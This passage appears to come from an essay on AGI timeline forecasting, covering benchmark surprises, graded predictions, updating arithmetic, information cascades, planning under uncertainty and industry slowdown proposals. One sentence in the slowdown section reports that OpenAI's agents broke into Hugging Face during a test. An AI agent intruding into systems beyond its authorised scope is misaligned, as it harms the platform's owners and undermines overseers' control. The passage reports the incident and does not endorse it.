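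How much of this counts depends on the forecast question. Alpöge guided Claude for months, so the Riemann proof meets LEAP's standard of substantial help from AI but not the Metaculus requirement that the AI work independently. The AI Impacts surveys asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-equipped laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Since OpenAI had a solution by September 2026, the task may already have been feasible by that definition in the autumn of 2025, less than a year after the researchers forecast 2054.

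A median forecast of 2054 doesn't rule out success in 2026. If the chance of success is the same each year, a median wait of 29 years implies about a 4% chance within 21 months. That is not far below Todd's 7% or the LEAP experts' 10%, both for the end of 2027. One surprise at odds of 1 in 10 or 1 in 25 would prove little, but the researchers had also been surprised in the same direction in 2022.

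Todd names two wrong assumptions. One was that FrontierMath scores would rise more slowly than they did. The other was that AI might do well on problems with known answers long before it had any new insights. Instead, FrontierMath scores reached 94% in the same month that OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes solution.

### Predictions that came too soon

The best-known failures in the other direction are statements by prominent individuals. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 of the most publicized predictions about AI. By September 2026 five had been settled, and only one had come true, Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These four had failed:

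- Geoffrey Hinton's from 2016, that AI would outperform radiologists within five years
- Dario Amodei's, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

One success in five is a bad record, but five predictions are a tiny sample, and the site looks for the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than most.

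The grading also mixes up what AI can do with how widely people use it. Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists and that hospitals should stop training new ones. AI Forecast Ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that AI had not replaced radiologists and that the advice was bad, but it doesn't show whether AI reads scans better than people do.

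Altman's prediction that AI would "join the workforce" in 2025 has a similar problem. *AI 2027* made nearly the same claim, describing that year's AI systems as functioning "more like employees". Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate, pointing to the rapid growth of Anthropic's coding agent, while other graders reached nearly the opposite verdict on Altman's prediction. The verdicts differ because neither phrase is precise enough to settle. Amodei's 90% prediction gives a number, but graders still have to decide whose code to count.

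Company leaders' predictions have tended to come true, but late. Todd estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

Forecasts of broader economic change have been much less dramatic. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. Revenue beat nearly everyone's forecasts, but $100 billion a year, though enormous for two young companies, is small compared with the world economy. Patel has argued that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but that their usefulness is growing only at the slower pace predicted by people with long timelines. Epoch AI thinks the results for 2025 largely support this, with revenue as the possible exception.

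### From milestones to AGI

Forecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than actually occurred, but this doesn't show that their AGI forecasts are also too slow, because the benchmarks mostly don't measure the abilities AI still needs to become AGI. Benchmark tasks have to be cheap to run and easy to mark. RE-Bench is supposed to represent AI research, but its problems are self-contained and give quick, clear feedback, whereas a real research team works on several things at once in a codebase of millions of lines. None of the benchmarks in the 2025 survey tested physical work, negotiating with other people, or running a project for months toward a goal that isn't fully defined. Under most definitions, AGI would have to do at least some of those things.

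Epoch AI compared respondents to the 2025 survey who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group scored slightly better on the benchmark questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The groups disagreed by years or decades about when machines would surpass people at everything, and a year of results gave no reason to trust one group's timelines over the other's.

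That makes sense if the disagreement is about what benchmarks mean. Lifland and Erdil could predict the same scores for next year and still disagree just as much about when AGI will arrive, because Erdil, who expects it to take decades, thinks the scores are weaker evidence of progress toward AGI. To test whose view is more accurate, someone would have to score forecasts of things benchmarks don't measure, such as how much work companies hand over entirely to AI. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data of this kind, partly because forecasters did worse at predicting real-world effects, for which they had few past figures to extrapolate from.

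Progress in mathematics partly answers the doubts about benchmarks. People had also objected that FrontierMath tested problems with known answers rather than original work, but AI systems produced original work almost immediately afterward. However, machines can check proofs, which makes mathematics one of the subjects where success on a benchmark is most likely to carry over to real work. This progress is weaker evidence about fields such as management, where people may argue for years over whether a decision was right.

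Accuracy over one year is also only limited evidence of accuracy over ten. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 210 days, METR's long-run figure, when it really doubles every 135 days, the rate in 2025. A level expected in one year would be reached about four months early, so the forecast would still look good, but a level expected in ten years would be reached more than three and a half years early. The error could be even larger, because the trend itself may change over ten years and forecasters can't be sure what level AGI requires.

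Todd's rule for company leaders has the same problem. If events they expect in six months take up to 18, their forecasts could be off by up to a year, or events could take up to three times as long as they forecast. Something forecast to take two years would then take at most three years in the first case and six in the second. We can't tell from six-month forecasts which is right.

Of these sources, only the 2016 survey is old enough to test forecasts over a full decade. Its respondents were fairly accurate about tasks they expected AI to do within about seven years, but their date for proving theorems for the top mathematics journals was 40 years too late. It is too soon to tell whether most of their other very late dates, such as 2046 for a bestselling novel, are also far too late or are too early.

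## What can be inferred from repeated shortening

For milestones that can already be checked, forecasters have more often predicted dates that were too late than too early. If their AGI dates are also too late, the next revision should move them earlier, and a reader might as well make that adjustment now. Whether this follows depends on how forecasts should change as evidence arrives and on what caused the past revisions.

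### Predicting the next revision

A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a forecaster sees a 70% chance that the next generation of AI models will be a large advance. If it is, they will put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their probability today should then be 45% (0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10).

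Forecasters can follow this rule and still know which way their forecast will probably move, although people often think the rule forbids it. This forecaster is 70% confident that they will revise upward. They can't make the revision now because the likely success would raise their probability by only 15 points, while the less likely disappointment would lower it by 35. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They will almost certainly become slightly more confident, but there is a 1% chance that their confidence will collapse.

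The rule does limit how far forecasters should expect their estimates to move. As Carlsmith explains, nobody should see more than a 50% chance that their probability will ever double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. Ajeya Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% in 2020 to 35% two years later. In 2020 she should have seen at most a 43% chance (15 ÷ 35) that her estimate would ever reach 35%. The revision was therefore mildly surprising at most, and part of it came from an easier milestone, a kind of change the rule doesn't cover.

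A short run of earlier dates is also weak evidence of a mistake. If each revision has a 70% chance of moving the date earlier, three in a row will do so about a third of the time. Hundreds of forecasters revising in the same direction adds little to that evidence, because they were all watching the same history of AI. If progress was at the fast end of what was reasonable to expect, they would all have shortened their timelines without having reasoned badly.

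A long run of shortened estimates is harder to attribute to luck than a short one, and there is direct evidence that some people gave too little weight to fast progress. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, yet he still became more worried when he tried the new ones, because advanced AI had seemed abstract until then. In 2021 he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together, these estimates implied that he would see only about an 8% risk once such systems arrived. He realized that he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate. His forecast was about danger, but people can make the same mistake with dates if they expect better models and wait to see them before revising.

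Forecasters can also revise for years in one direction because they are still learning how the world works. *Learning about the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2024) studied professional forecasts of interest rates and official forecasts of American economic growth, and found that they were biased, with errors that could be predicted from the forecasters' own revisions. The 2021 version of the paper calls inattention an unlikely cause, since professionals follow the data constantly. People who reason correctly but don't know which long-run pattern the economy follows would make the same errors. The bias is visible afterward, but the forecasters could not have removed it at the time without already knowing the pattern.

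A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay recalls an argument from about 2018 to 2021, based on an OpenAI estimate that the computing power used for training doubled every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single training run would cost around $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend had to stop, and a slump would probably follow unless AGI arrived first. According to the comment, computing power was doubling every six to ten months, so growth could continue for longer. People who accepted the original estimate had a reason to expect AGI later, and the correction was new evidence that weakened that reason.

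*Somewhat against “just update all the way”* argues against telling people to "just update all the way" when their beliefs show a steady trend. The Metaculus record shows how badly this advice can work. Between 2020 and October 2022, the site's date for general AI moved from about 2070 to 2040, or roughly 15 years earlier per year. Extending that trend would have put AGI at around the end of 2023. Someone who expected in February 2025 that the date would move earlier again would also have been wrong, because by October it was three and a half years later.

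The latest forecast should already include whatever evidence led forecasters to shorten their estimates. Treating the shortening as a further sign that AGI is near counts that evidence twice, unless forecasters are still reacting too little to new evidence. They may be, but those who have noticed the repeated shortening may have corrected for it, or corrected too much.

### How dates drift later

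The rule about averages applies to probabilities. Median dates behave differently, and a consistent forecaster should often expect theirs to move later.

Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster believes AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't arrived already, and that the median is 20 years away. The yearly chance p must satisfy (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.5, so p is about 3.4%. If five years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the yearly chance is still 3.4% and the median is still 20 years away, so the median date has moved from 2046 to 2051.

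| Years passed without AGI | Chance of waiting this long | Median date | Chance of AGI by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2046 | 50% |
| 5 | 84% | 2051 | 41% |
| 10 | 71% | 2056 | 29% |
| 15 | 59% | 2061 | 16% |

In 2026 this forecaster can therefore be 84% confident that their median will have moved from 2046 to 2051 by 2031. This is consistent with the current forecast because the other 16% is the chance that AGI arrives by 2031. Averaged over both cases, the probability of AGI by 2046 is still 50% (0.84 × 41% + 0.16 × 100%, allowing for rounding).

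Evidence of faster progress has to outweigh this drift before the date can move earlier. Just to keep the median at 2046 after five years, the forecaster would need evidence about 1.5 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2046 as if it won't. If the same person is forecasting the same thing, a date that has moved earlier reflects even stronger evidence.

The size of the drift depends on the forecast. Someone who sees no chance of AGI in the next five years learns nothing when it fails to arrive in that time, so their date shouldn't drift, and any change in it measures the evidence. For someone who sees a constant yearly chance, the change in the years remaining measures the evidence, because it includes the drift that the evidence had to overcome.

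The choice of measure makes little difference for the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, which were only about a year apart. It matters more for the six years between 2016 and 2022, when the estimated date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave HLMI a small chance of arriving by 2022, so the right measure lies somewhere in between. The nearly unchanged date may therefore be modest evidence of faster progress.

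The same arithmetic applies to the large shift on Metaculus. A forecaster in 2020 who assumed a constant yearly chance of AGI and a median 50 years away would have given it a 13% chance of arriving by 2030. By early 2025, Metaculus gave it about 50%. Under the rule on how far probabilities should move, a 13% forecast has at most a 26% chance of rising to 50%. The forecasters of 2020 may have had a differently shaped curve, but a reasonable forecast with a distant median can still undergo a very large revision.

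### Is AGI always 20 years away?

Skeptics have long said that AGI is always the same distance in the future. In a review of past forecasts, Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, reports two versions of this complaint. One is that people always predict AI will arrive in 20 years, and the other is that they always predict it will arrive just before they die.

There is almost no support for the idea that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the same collection that cut it from 95 public predictions to 65, found essentially no correlation between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was (−0.017).

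There is more evidence that predictions place AI about 20 years away whenever they are made. In the original collection, 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, and 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. In the cleaned data, AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar numbers of years until AI. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the number of years it gave was only 0.13. But most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another, which leaves little time for a trend to appear.

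Armstrong and Sotala thought the evidence was especially damaging because experts and non-experts favored the same span. Grace found that they had misread a column recording how each person reached a prediction as one recording whether the person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong then recalculated the results for the actual groups:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
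|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except "others", although the data were sparse. But nearly three quarters of AI researchers outside the AGI field chose a different span. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless repeated the finding about experts and non-experts in 2026, a decade after Grace's correction.

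Even if forecasters always said AGI was the same number of years away, that would not prove they were being foolish. The forecaster in the drift example says "20 years" in 2026, 2031 and 2036, and is consistent throughout. The criticism is reasonable only if people keep giving that answer while the evidence changes, or if their answers imply a chance of early arrival that a long record of failure makes hard to believe.

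Recent forecasts don't fit well with the charge that AGI is always predicted to be the same number of years away. The predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 24 in the AI Impacts surveys, and the predicted wait for AGI on Metaculus fell from 50 years in 2020 to about five in early 2025.

### How independent the methods are

In a RAND report, Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction platforms and computing models all moved toward earlier dates, and that this consistency across "independent methods strengthens the signal". They rate the shift in timelines as a highly robust signal but the specific dates as unreliable.

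Agreement between methods is much stronger evidence when the methods are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and that the estimate from each of four methods is three times as likely to move earlier if this is true as if it is false. If the methods are independent and all four estimates move earlier, the odds are multiplied by 81 (3⁴) and the chance rises to 95%. If all four are reacting to the same thing in the same way, the odds only triple, and the chance rises to 43%.

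The methods have a lot in common:

- **Model releases.** The researchers' dates moved after ChatGPT, and the reasoning models of late 2024 and the coding agents of late 2025 affected forecasters of every kind.
- **Data.** Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizon chart and Epoch AI's figures on computing power. In November 2026, METR's study of one company led the AI Futures Project, Cotra and Tom Davidson to expect faster progress within weeks.
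- **People.** Eli Lifland co-founded Samotsvety, builds models at the AI Futures Project and helped to analyze the AI Digest survey. FutureSearch, which charts other people's revisions, also worked on the timelines model for *AI 2027*.
- **Published dates.** Epoch AI's review combined forecasts from Metaculus and Samotsvety, and the 2022 forecasting tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

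Sarma and colleagues present some of the evidence against their own claim. They warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. They also treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology companies spend on AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, but acknowledge that the biggest investors often make the boldest predictions, so the spending and the predictions reinforce each other. Companies may also invest because they fear falling behind a rival, regardless of when they expect AGI.

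As further support, they cite an "independent" European assessment that found AGI plausible between 2030 and 2040 or earlier. That assessment reviewed the same evidence, and RAND published it too. A second review can catch errors of interpretation, but it adds no new observations about AI.

Forecasts can also affect when AGI arrives. Sarma and colleagues compare them to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular rate. The chip industry adopted that rate as a target, and Gordon Moore called the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Predictions that AGI will arrive soon may likewise bring it closer if they attract money and researchers. In that case, forecasters who copied one another could turn out to be right, even though their agreement was poor evidence at the time.

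Still, the methods are partly independent of one another. The Metaculus date had already moved about 30 years closer before the researchers' date moved much. Few of the researchers surveyed in 2023 had thought much about when HLMI would arrive, so most were probably not following Metaculus or studying Cotra's model. People corrected the growth rates in the computing models using measurements of hardware and algorithms, not other people's opinions.

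Agreement between methods therefore protects well against faults that affect only one of them. For example, a change in who uses Metaculus can't explain the shift in the surveys, and survey wording can't explain why a model's forecast changes when someone corrects its inputs. Agreement protects much less against an error they might all share, such as assuming that progress in software and mathematics will carry over quickly to other work. The methods also agree only on the direction of change. In 2026, forecasts by Metaculus and by the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) were still 17 years apart.

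### Information cascades

Forecasters can agree because of an information cascade, which is a worse reason than shared evidence. In a cascade, people sensibly give weight to what others have said, until new forecasts just repeat earlier ones and stop adding information.

Suppose people take turns forecasting whether AGI will come "soon" or "late". Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier forecasts but not the evidence behind them. The first two people follow their own evidence. If both say "soon", a third person whose evidence points to "late" is outnumbered two to one and reasonably says "soon" as well. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a hundred people may agree based on only two people's evidence.

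If the first two forecasters disagree, their forecasts cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. A cascade begins when a pair agrees, and that pair is wrong about 16% of the time (0.09 ÷ 0.58). If 25 people had forecast without hearing one another, the majority would have been wrong less than 2% of the time.

Real forecasters publish probabilities and reasons, which makes a complete cascade less likely. Some also try to prevent one. In the discussion of *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, one forecaster says his stated probabilities are closer to his own view than to the one he reaches after considering other people's opinions. Deferring to others would make his median somewhat later, so imitation doesn't always favor short timelines. He also finds the two views hard to separate, because his own comes from talking to many people.

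### Four causes of a moving date

A group's forecast of when AGI will arrive can change because its members have new evidence, because the membership has changed, because they now define AGI differently, or because they are copying one another. All four can produce the same graph, but only new evidence gives an outsider a reason to change their own estimate.

Changing the mix of people who make predictions can shift the average by years. In AI Impacts' dataset, the median prediction since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. If AGI researchers went from a quarter of a group to three quarters, the weighted average of these two dates would move nine years earlier without anyone changing their mind. People who volunteer predictions also differ from those who answer surveys. When AI Impacts compared similar groups, about half of the surveys gave later dates than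 the public statements, and the typical difference was around a decade. A chart that begins with surveys and ends with public statements could therefore show timelines shortening even if opinion had stayed the same.

Different data would reveal each cause:

| Cause | Expected pattern | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence | People revise soon after a result, by about as much as they had said they would | Forecasts made in advance for each possible result |
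| Changed membership | The group's date moves, but the people who stay keep their dates | Repeated forecasts from the same people |
| Changed meaning | The date for "AGI" moves, but dates for precisely described tasks do not | Old and new definitions put to the same people at the same time |
| Imitation | People revise after seeing a prominent forecast that contains no new evidence | Forecasts made before and after a randomly chosen half see other people's dates |

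Existing data can rule out some of these causes. Changes in membership explain little of the shift in the researchers' HLMI date between 2022 and 2023, and the definition stayed the same. But the dates for individual tasks barely moved, as one would expect if researchers had begun to interpret "every task" differently. New evidence about the generality of AI could also explain this.

The wording of the Metaculus question has been fixed since 2020, but the people forecasting on it have changed. To tell how much this turnover has shortened the estimate, the site would need to compare the full histories of people who forecast throughout the period with those of people who joined or left. FutureSearch's chart of named individuals shows that many people did change their minds, but not whether they were responding to evidence or copying others.

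LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can better separate the causes of shorter estimates. Asking its AGI question again would remove most of the doubt about whether a change came from different respondents or different wording. Studies that return to earlier respondents, as Baobao Zhang and colleagues did with 49 people in 2019, have the same advantage but need many more respondents.

Asking for conditional forecasts in advance would be the most informative addition to these surveys. A panel could give its chance of AGI by 2040 if AI reaches a certain level on a test by next December, its chance if AI falls short, and how likely it thinks each result is. The average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely each result is, should equal the panel's present forecast. If it doesn't, the organizers can tell that the forecasts are inconsistent before any result comes in.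 If the forecasts are consistent but the panel later revises by much more than it said it would, something besides the test result has moved its forecast, such as other news, other people's dates or seeing the new system at work.

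## Planning with uncertain arrival dates

Governments, companies and funders have to decide how to prepare for AGI before anyone knows which forecasts are right. Even with a good forecast, they can make mistakes by using only part of it or by applying it to a decision that depends on something else.

### A program that takes four years

Suppose a government is considering a safety program that would take four years to build. It would have to train inspectors, set up secure testing centers and pass a law that lets the inspectors into AI companies. The forecast it trusts has a median of six years until AGI. An official who looks only at the median will conclude that the program will be ready two years before AGI arrives.

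To find the chance that AGI arrives first, the official needs the whole spread of the forecast. One simple curve with the usual lopsided shape is

chance of AGI within t years = t² / (t² + m²)

where m is the median wait. Under this curve, the 10% date comes after a third of the median wait and the 90% date after three times the median wait. A six-year median therefore goes with a 10% chance within two years and a 90% chance within 18. The AI Futures Project describes a similar long tail of late dates in its own forecasts.

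The chance that AGI arrives within four years is 16 / (16 + 36), or 31%. If new evidence moves the median 18 months earlier, about as far as the AI Futures Project's medians moved in the first quarter of 2026, the chance rises to 16 / (16 + 20.25), or 44%. To bring the chance back to 31%, the government would have to finish the program in three years.

The width of a forecast matters about as much as its median. Two other forecasters could also give a median of six years, and a headline would report all three forecasts as "AGI in six years". A more confident forecaster, with an 80% range of about three and a half to ten and a half years, would give a 16% chance of AGI within four years. A much less confident one, with an 80% range of eight months to 54 years, would give 40%. (Replacing the squares in the formula with fourth powers produces the narrower forecast, and removing them produces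 the wider one.)

Scenarios are especially easy to misread in this way. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. Anyone who plans for the year in the title is therefore relying on the midpoint of one person's forecast and ignoring the rest of its range. Lifland also says that vague stories are more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to think through, even if each is unlikely.

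### Starting too early or too late

The government could instead wait two years for better evidence before starting. The program would then be ready in six years, not four.

Let E be the extra cost of starting two years early. It includes the upkeep of testing centers that have little to test, equipment and rules designed for the wrong kind of AI, and whatever else the money would have bought. Let L be the extra damage if AGI arrives before the program is ready. Starting now is the better choice if

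(added chance of being late because of the wait) × L > E

| Median wait for AGI | Chance of being late, starting now | Chance of being late, starting in two years | Added chance | Start now if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 years | 44% | 64% | 20 points | 5 × E |
| 6 years | 31% | 50% | 19 points | 5 × E |
| 10 years | 14% | 26% | 13 points | 8 × E |
| 20 years | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 23 × E |

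Moving the median estimate from 6 years to 4.5 makes the program much more likely to be late, but it hardly changes the case for starting now. With either median, starting now makes sense if the harm from being caught unprepared is more than about five times the cost of starting early. The shorter estimate is more a reason to build faster, or to have something simpler ready in the meantime. Officials can also agree on when to start even if they disagree about the arrival date by more than a decade. If the harm is 50 times the cost, even those who expect AGI in 20 years should start now.

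The calculation is crude because it treats an unfinished program as useless and a finished one as fully effective, and because nobody knows L. The argument can also be abused, since anyone can justify any program by assuming a large enough L.

Sarma and colleagues present both sides of this argument in a RAND report. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have paid early for testing facilities and skilled staff, but it could still use them.

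However, premature rules could burden startups more than large companies, discourage open-source development and stop people from using AI for defense. They could also deter research, and nobody can count the discoveries lost as a result. Sarma and colleagues point out that these harms are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and delayed, whereas a disaster is vivid and people can say who failed to prevent it. In the example, E is therefore probably larger than the program's budget would suggest.

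### The milestone that matters for the decision

Many decisions depend on when AI will have a particular effect or ability rather than on when AGI will arrive. A labor ministry deciding when to expand unemployment insurance needs to know when large numbers of people will lose their jobs. A date for the automated coder is little help, and the survey dates for machines doing all tasks and for machines doing all occupations are 69 years apart. A health agency worried about engineered diseases needs a date for one dangerous ability, which AI might acquire years before it can do most jobs.

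Some problems also need attention before AI is advanced enough to help solve them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to speed up research could compress a century of technological progress into a few years. People would then face a series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons, AI-assisted dictatorship, ownership of resources in space and the moral status of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that these decisions can't all be left to a future superintelligence, because some of the problems arise early and some chances to act are soon lost.

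Other decisions depend on what happens after AGI arrives. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than AI does, which will limit how fast society is transformed. They give the example of medicine, where AI might speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm.

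Suppose finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from 12 years to eight. Halving the testing time would save just as much, without any advance in AI. A health ministry that wants new drugs sooner can therefore work on shortening trials, whatever it believes about AGI. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point when they criticize people who say that trials are slow without asking whether they could be faster, for example by testing more drugs in computer simulations or by reforming the regulators.

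Kapoor and colleagues divide opinion about AI by two questions: whether it will be transformative, and whether institutions will limit its effects. They write that many heads of AI companies answer yes to the first and ignore the second, as do some of the industry's harshest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people recognize the limits but want to keep existing professions and organizations as they are. Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both questions, and want institutions to reform while staying stable enough to get through the change. They also want society to be better able to withstand harm from AI that safety training fails to prevent.

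Their view also affects how much weight to give forecasts that depend on AI improving itself. Most tests of this ability use tasks whose results are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR's report on Anthropic, from the same month, is hard to compare with this result, because AI can greatly speed up a human research team without being able to write a good paper alone.

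Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicted that safety rules would continue to slow AI's spread through high-stakes work. The AI Futures Project replies in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will probably begin to improve itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make such limits irrelevant.

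A superintelligent system could probably overcome some limits but not others. It might predict a drug's side effects so well that some trials became unnecessary. But a regulator would still have to decide to trust the prediction, and patients would have to agree to take the drug. A planner can't assume that either will happen as soon as the system exists.

### Forecasts that change faster than budgets and laws

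On 16 August 2026, the AI Futures Project said in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines "haven't changed much". Twelve weeks later, all its forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Few legislatures could draft, debate and pass a law in that time, and many governments set their budgets a year at a time.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI went from barely being able to program to doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

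Even a government that could move quickly would be unwise to follow every revision. An agency that tied its deadline to the Metaculus median would have aimed for April 2030 in early 2025, moved to October 2033 that autumn, and returned to April 2030 by late 2026, with nearly two years less to meet it. Sarma and colleagues give similar reasons for steadily funding research, training and computing facilities, which take years to produce results and are expensive to stop and restart.

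A planner can work out in advance how large a revision it would take to change a decision. In the example, if L is ten times E, the government should start now at a median of ten years but wait at a median of 20. It can therefore ignore a move from six years to four and a half, but should reconsider if the median moves from 20 years to ten.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their forecast for 2027. Many other forecasters make the same assumption without stating it. The assumption mattered less when few people in the industry wanted to slow down.

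In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress until no one could understand or control the resulting systems, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

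The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI paused its own model training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to protect itself. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

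At the end of November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain:

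| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for each new model | TED-AI (expert level in virtually all fields) | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | TED-AI | About 3.5–5 months |

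The six-week delay gains only two or three days because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. A waiting period gains more because it applies to each new model, so every round of AI-assisted research starts later. Lifland generously assumed that the 60–90-day rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. It also did not predict how much AI was speeding up research in 2026, so these figures could be wrong by more than that.

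None of these delays would help the four-year program much. If the strictest rule moved the six-year median five months later, the chance of AGI arriving first would fall from 31% to 28%.

A much longer slowdown is possible, but its supporters disagree about what it should involve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, but he wants to "slow down enough" to avoid disaster. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

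Planners can't rely on voluntary delays either, because a company can end them at any time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic's earlier call for a way to slow development was genuine, and thought Amodei wanted to go "full speed ahead". Anthropic has since delayed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that delaying the run gains almost no time, but he calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

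A forecast used for planning should therefore include the chance of a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down, but a 20% chance if governments intervene strongly. If the forecaster thinks strong intervention is 25% likely, the overall chance is 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%).

### Forecasts that influence what happens

Suppose the forecaster publishes the 60% figure, and it alarms enough politicians to make strong intervention 50% likely. The overall chance then falls to 40%. If politicians instead respond by subsidizing AI companies so they can win a race with China, the chance rises. The estimate changes in both cases, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the technology.

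According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and researchers, and may also convince regulators that the matter is urgent. Pessimistic ones may discourage investment or make officials complacent. Shared expectations can also help organizations coordinate their plans, as Moore's law did for chipmakers and governments.

The AI Futures Project has tried to influence events more openly. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), and in July 2026 some of its authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If governments adopted the proposal, the project's forecasts would prove far too early, and this would be a success. Nobody could then be sure whether the forecasts had been wrong or had prevented what they described.

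Anyone who uses a forecast to choose a policy should ask how the date would change under each option. Sarma and colleagues think officials have neglected forecasts partly because forecasters seldom answer this question. A 20% chance of some event is little help to a minister who wants to know whether a treaty would reduce it to 10%. Lifland's table of delays gives estimates for different policies, but only one small team has produced such estimates, and its model is hard to test.

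### RAND's framework

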